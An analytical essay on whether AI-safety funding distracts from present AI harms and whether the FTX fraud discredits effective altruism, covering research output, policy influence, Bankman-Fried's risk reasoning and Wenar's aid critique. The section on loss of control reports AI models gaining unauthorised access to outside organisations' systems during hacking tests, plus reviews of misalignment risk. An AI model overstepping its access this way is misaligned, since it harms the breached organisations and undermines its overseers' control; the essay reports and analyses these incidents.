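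These examples show where the money went, but not where it would have gone if donors hadn't funded AI safety. A donor afraid of extinction might have given to pandemic prevention instead of research on facial recognition. To show that AI safety drew resources away from present harms, critics would need to find funders who cut their spending on AI ethics, or researchers who left that field because the grants were elsewhere. The research on how donors built up AI safety doesn't measure either.

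Publication figures give a rough idea of where researchers work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. If safety had drawn researchers away from ethics, the ethics count would probably be smaller. But the sample leaves out journals and the web forums that safety researchers use, and it can't show how large the ethics field would have grown without competition.

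The study is mainly about collaboration. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorships were within one field. Of all possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers assigned the field labels at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appeared in 58 percent of the shortest chains between the fields.

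Most of the concentration in that last figure comes from a few people co-authoring with a great many others, since the top 1 percent still accounted for 52.9 percent when the labels were randomly shuffled. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of a dangerous dependence on a few go-betweens than it first appears. The split between the two fields is also less clean than it looks from the headline number, because 51 percent of these authors had used keywords from both fields somewhere in their papers.

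Even if researchers who rarely write together take nothing from each other, their separation may keep technical researchers away from methods they need. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to place less value on studies of human subjects. Researchers from all backgrounds wanted more evidence of how AI affects people, but they lacked time, funding and access to participants. The shortage of evidence particularly holds back work on present harms, since finding out how labelling violent text affects workers requires asking some of them. Bo and colleagues attribute the shortage to limited resources, methodological habits and institutional pressures, and do not blame fear of extinction.

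### Lawmakers

In AlgorithmWatch's most concrete example of influence on lawmakers, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser, Max Katz, with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a series of forums in 2023 and 2024. This shows that a funder worried about catastrophe had access to an important office. To show that this access drew attention from present harms, AlgorithmWatch would also need to identify something that Heinrich or the forums neglected as a result.

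Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a field help determine whom governments treat as experts. If "AI safety" means catastrophic risks from future systems, a government that asks for advice on safety may never hear from people who study bias or privacy, even if nobody in that government decided that present harms matter less. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, and would include people who study present harms and people who study catastrophic risks in political discussions. A narrow definition seems to be the most plausible way for concern about catastrophe to distract lawmakers from present harms, and it is fairly easy to fix.

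International advice on AI shows signs of such a split. *Mind the Gap!* describes major reports on AI safety that concentrate on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias, and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that covers fairness but not long-term catastrophe.

The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics, because it emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits prioritize warming over local air pollution. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because it is also an international problem when an American company's filters depend on low-paid workers in Kenya.

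### Is loss of control still hypothetical?

The distraction argument contrasts real harms with speculative ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that weaken this contrast. OpenAI said in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, where Luccioni worked when she opposed the pause letter. Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, and later found a fourth incident.

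Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. So Claude did not have to break out of a sealed environment, and human carelessness accounts for a good part of what happened. Anthropic did not identify one of the incidents, which dated from January, until August, after an earlier search had missed it. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

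A few break-ins during tests are much less serious than an AI that nobody can stop, and the evidence for that larger danger is mostly expert judgement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low. It had rated the risk very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

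Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If models keep improving, reassurance based on what they can't yet do will not last.

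Regulators are already dealing with the break-ins. The European Commission was discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), and in October it sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

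If the Commission imposes fines, AlgorithmWatch's point about companies will be somewhat weaker, because a company that failed to control a model would lose money well before any question of extinction arose. The investigations would also concern a loss of control that has already affected real organisations, so the critics can no longer call every loss of control speculative, though they can still say that about extinction.

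## Does the FTX fraud discredit effective altruist reasoning?

Wired published Leif Wenar's essay "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" on 27 March 2024, the day before a judge in Manhattan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser 2024) quotes a subtitle of the essay that proposed putting Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial as well. Most of the replies to Wenar, however, are about foreign aid. A fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange can't show whether malaria charities do hidden harm, so the two subjects need separate treatment.

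### Bankman-Fried and the movement

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when William MacAskill told him about earning to give. Táíwò and Stein write in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that he followed MacAskill's advice and became a securities trader, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism before starting FTX. MacAskill later sat on the board of the FTX Future Fund. Mounk adds in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that many of the movement's intellectual leaders were Bankman-Fried's close friends.

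80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the effective altruism movement, recorded the podcast interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022) in February of that year. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's entire staff resigned. Six days later 80,000 Hours said it no longer endorsed him as an example of an ambitious, high-impact career.

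Sam Bankman-Fried misappropriated billions of dollars of FTX customers' money, according to the Justice Department announcement reprinted in YubaNet's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years* (2024). He also defrauded FTX's investors of more than $1.7 billion and lenders to his trading firm, Alameda Research, of more than $1.3 billion. A jury found him guilty on seven counts in November 2023. DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024) reports that the court rejected his claim at sentencing that customers would not lose money. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

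The movement influenced Sam Bankman-Fried's career and gave him a public platform. Táíwò and Stein argue that his reputation as an altruist also helped FTX attract investment. None of this shows that effective altruist ideas led him to steal. The best evidence that they did is what he said about risk.

### The double-or-nothing bet

In an early 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler), Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure "Benthamite" utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He also felt strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected value and not about how widely the possible outcomes vary.

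Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said the two Earths would have to be in universes that didn't interact, since otherwise people might have colonised the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the odds were real. But he defended the bet as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen said that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

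Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ times its starting value, but the chance that anything still exists is only 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does (start = 1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

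Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22 percent but leave only about one chance in 840 that anyone is alive, and all of the expected value comes from that outcome. Each further round adds another 2 percent, so someone who follows expected value one round at a time will always agree to play again, even though a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

People usually avoid such bets because of diminishing returns. A second billion dollars adds little to a rich person's happiness. Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that this doesn't apply to doing good, because "more good is more good" and the world's problems are vast. The programme's notes gave the example that a 10 percent chance of donating $15 billion is better than a certain $1 billion, because its expected value is $1.5 billion. That is sensible advice for a small donor, whose failure other donors would barely notice,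 but poor advice for a movement's largest funder, whose failure would remove a good part of its budget. Wiblin later published clarifications of his own views on diminishing returns and risk.

Diminishing returns don't give a reason to refuse the bet in Cowen's game, though, because the stakes are value itself, not money. To refuse, a person has to give up risk-neutrality about value, believe that value has an upper limit, or hold that nobody may gamble with other people's existence whatever the odds.

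Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, relays a courtroom report that Judge Kaplan brought up this willingness to flip a coin over life on Earth when he sentenced Bankman-Fried. It is reasonable to see the same appetite for risk in the coin flip and the fraud. But the coin flip involves no deception, and a risk-neutral person who respected other people's property would have gambled only with his own. Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may explain why he made such large bets, but not why he thought he could make them with money he took from customers who had not agreed to risk it.

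### Do effective altruists have to take the bet?

*Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023), a defence published a few months before Wenar's essay, argues that effective altruism doesn't require anyone to accept that a good result justifies harming people, or to devote all their resources to doing good. The movement shares with utilitarianism the claim that, other things being equal, doing more good is better than doing less. Chappell limits earning to give to permissible careers, and says that a hitman or a drug dealer may well be unable to make up for the job with donations. He adds that even a utilitarian has practical reasons to follow ordinary moral rules.

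These limits would have ruled out what Bankman-Fried did. They also work better than telling him to calculate more carefully, because a rule against stealing does not depend on his estimate of how likely he is to get caught. A careful utilitarian could have concluded that the fraud had negative expected value, given what its discovery would do to customers and to the causes Bankman-Fried supported. But a person about to commit fraud is badly placed to judge whether he will be caught.

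Much of the criticism, however, is about the movement rather than the ideas Chappell defends. He thinks how actual effective altruists behave is of limited philosophical interest, and he leaves aside whether relying on a few billionaires distorts their organisations, which is the problem FTX raised. A defender on the movement's forum compared accepting Bankman-Fried's donations to a charity accepting money from Al Capone, and noted that the movement's leaders had urged people for years to respect commonsense norms. The comparison is too kind to the movement, because effective altruists had persuaded Bankman-Fried to take up his line of work.

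Schliesser is willing to assume that GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar, benefits the world, but he doubts that the movement as a whole does. He says it "went all in on SBF" and thinks it let billionaires' economic interests capture its thinking. Táíwò and Stein blame the structure of philanthropy, where donors can withdraw their money if an organisation displeases them and hardly anything constrains the donors. They mention proposals to give the people affected by a charity's work democratic control of its funds.

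Táíwò and Stein also think the scandal reflects badly on the movement's judgement about risk. They write that a fraud at a crypto company was far more likely than the remote catastrophes that effective altruists pretend they can manage. This is a fair complaint about how little the movement's leaders checked their main donor. But FTX deceived professional investors too, and failing to notice a friend's dishonesty is weak evidence of how likely a pandemic or an AI disaster is.

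### Wenar's charge that aid does hidden harm

Wenar's respondents quote him as accepting that giving to aid can be admirable, in the way that doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects. His complaint is that effective altruists advertise the benefits and play down the side effects. GiveWell's front page shows how many lives it thinks it has saved, and he thinks a more honest one would also show how many deaths it believes it has caused. His examples include:

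- Families use anti-malaria bednets for fishing, which may deplete the fish.
- Armed men have attacked places that hold a vaccination charity's money, and in one case a bandit killed two people and kidnapped two children.
- Charities hire health workers away from government clinics, which can increase infant mortality.
- Aid projects can provoke attacks by insurgents.

GiveWell replied on the movement's forum that its research does account for side effects and unintended consequences. It said most of the essay's information was available on GiveWell's website and some of what Wired published was misleading or inaccurate.

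GiveWell's defenders have strong evidence on bednets. Researchers test the nets by giving them to some villages at random and comparing death rates with those in villages that got none. In a 2003 Kenyan trial, people used only about 66 percent of the nets as intended, but the researchers counted every household in the villages that received them, so the estimated benefit already accounts for the nets that were not used properly. A Cochrane review of five randomised trials found that treated nets reduced child deaths from all causes by 17 percent, saving 5.6 lives for every 1,000 children protected.

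The trials measure how many children survive despite the fishing, but they would probably miss damage to a fishery that appeared years later or further down the river. Researchers had no data on whether harmful amounts of insecticide wash out of the nets. The trials could also miss harm from the loss of health workers, since a clinic that loses its nurse may be outside the trial area. Crary (2024) adds that aid experts knew before effective altruism existed that randomised trials don't guarantee success in real life. These are all reasons for wider margins of error, but they aren't evidence that the harms come anywhere near the benefits.

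The bandit example makes little difference to the estimated cost of saving a life. GiveWell estimated that the vaccination programme saved a life for every $4,559, or about 22 lives for every $100,000. If two people died in robberies for every $100,000 donated, which a forum reader called an unreasonable assumption, the cost per life saved, net of those deaths, would rise to about $5,000.

In *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2024) objects that Wenar's argument would count equally against government aid, older charities and welfare programmes at home, all of which can have unintended consequences and burn out their staff. He also responds to Wenar's scorn for a passage in which MacAskill cites the rise in life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa, from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56. Even if nearly a trillion dollars of aid had added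 only one year to African lives and achieved nothing else, Quiggin says, that would be at least a billion years of life at roughly $1,000 each, whereas rich countries pay $50,000 or more for an extra year.

Quiggin overstates his case when he says that Wenar's central premise is that aid generally does more harm than good. Still, once Wenar grants that aid can be admirable, he needs to show that the harms are large, not just list them. Wenar also proposes that people facing a big decision look someone dear to them in the eye and say they would go ahead even if that person could be among those hurt. His critics answer that a donor who decides not to give should also have to picture a loved one dying of malaria.

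Wenar's criticism of the precision of some numbers was stronger. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that giving $3,000 to the Clean Air Task Force, a lobbying group, would prevent 3,000 metric tons of carbon emissions a year. Wenar traced the figure to a report built on "best guesses" and interviews with the group and its funders. On the forum, a researcher from the organisation behind the estimate agreed that MacAskill should not have used it as his main evidence, and recalled advising against it. The organisation had stopped relying on the estimate by 2020, about two years before the book came out.

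### Who answers to the people affected?

Wenar also wants donors to give poor people power and be accountable to them. His example is Aaron James, a philosopher and surfer who helps people he knows on an Indonesian island and has to face them if something goes wrong.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose reply Schliesser quotes, objects that most of the world's money is far from most of its poverty, so if the rich helped only people they knew, they would abandon those in the greatest need. One of Schliesser's readers objects that Wenar never meant everyone to copy James, and that the story is about shifting power. Schliesser answers that one person's noble efforts in a faraway place are still not a plausible alternative.

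GiveWell's reply to Wenar doesn't answer this charge. An organisation can publish every side effect it knows about and still give a mother in Malawi no say in whether the programme continues. Publishing makes it transparent to donors, but to be accountable to her it would need to give her some way to object and be heeded. Several forum readers were surprised that Wenar left out GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash to spend as they choose. It gives recipients a good deal of power and works at a scale that James could not.

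Schliesser takes the argument further than Wenar does. Effective altruists often start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond. Schliesser thinks it is a fair guide to immediate duties but a bad model of development, because nobody asks how the child came to be in the water. South Korea became rich within a generation, and he is fairly confident that foreign charity was not a main cause. He thinks freer trade and migration, better institutions and secure property rights might do more than donations.

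In his book *Blood Oil*, Wenar recommends that rich countries restrict trade in resources from dictatorships. The political theorist Chris Armstrong points out in a comment on Schliesser's post that Wenar ignores extensive research on how trade sanctions hurt the poor, which is the kind of neglect he accuses effective altruists of. Schliesser agrees that, judged by its consequences, the proposal isn't very helpful.

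### The open letter

Later in 2024 Wenar posted *Open Letter to Young EAs* on the movement's forum, in reply to young effective altruists who had written to him. Commenters found its tone and advice more constructive than the Wired essay's, but many readers downvoted it, and others asked them not to.

In the first part, Wenar argues that donors take credit for lives that many people helped to save, including the inventors of bednets, the workers who deliver them and the mothers who put them up. He concludes that a donor's share is small or even zero. Most commenters thought this was a mistake. To decide where to give, a donor needs to know how many people will live who would otherwise have died, however many others deserve thanks. One commenter compared the case to someone who saves a choking stranger with the Heimlich manoeuvre. The rescuer saved a life, and so did the rescuer's instructor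 and Henry Heimlich, and there is nothing wrong with counting the same life three times if nobody adds up the totals. Another put GiveWell's total at about 200,000 lives, which would leave 2,000 even if donors deserved only a hundredth of the credit.

The letter's second half is about judgement. Wenar advises young people to get wider experience and real-world feedback, and to ask whether they know enough to make recommendations on which other people's lives depend. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* finds significant flaws in the letter but seriously recommends it to anyone thinking about what the movement should become. Others said Wenar no longer deserved their attention because he had spread inaccuracies about bednets to a mass audience.

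### From poverty to AI

The disputes about fishing nets, bandits and nurses concern only global poverty work. Even if GiveWell had badly underestimated the harm its charities do, that would not be evidence about the danger of advanced AI. Guillaume Verdon, who leads the "effective accelerationist" movement for faster technological progress, nevertheless posted a link to Wenar's essay and declared victory.

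The charge of false precision matters more for AI than for malaria, because a bednet charity can count deaths and find out that it was wrong, while people trying to prevent human extinction may never learn whether they made a difference. Forum readers who defended parts of Wenar's case worried that probabilities based on belief can easily reflect wishful thinking. Chappell accepts that the value of such projects is hard to quantify, but thinks some would be worthwhile on almost any reasonable estimate. He also cites Shulman and Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risks is probably cost-effective even if only people alive today count.

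Bostrom's calculation about 10^58 future people has the same weakness as Cowen's game, which is that nearly all the expected value comes from an extremely unlikely outcome. Anyone who refuses the game for that reason should also be wary of the calculation, but can still fear for people alive today.

Cowen's game can even support caution about AI. A company that accepts some chance of killing everyone in return for a much better future is making a similar bet on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The company could not make that bet under Huw Price's principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Rejecting Bankman-Fried's reasoning is therefore a reason to distrust anyone who justifies building or funding advanced AI by arguing that the benefits outweigh the danger on average, but not a reason to dismiss AI risk. Bankman-Fried was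 himself a major investor in Anthropic.

Wenar's demand for accountability also applies to AI. One commenter on his open letter said it would be amazing if the whole world had to answer his question, whether we know enough, before doing anything in AI. But AI companies have strong financial reasons to go ahead without an answer, so the commenter thought people worried about AI should also consider who would act in their place if they held back. This argument supports lobbying for safety rules, because staying silent would leave the debate to the companies. It is a weaker reason to join a company and build the technology, since every competitor can make the same excuse.
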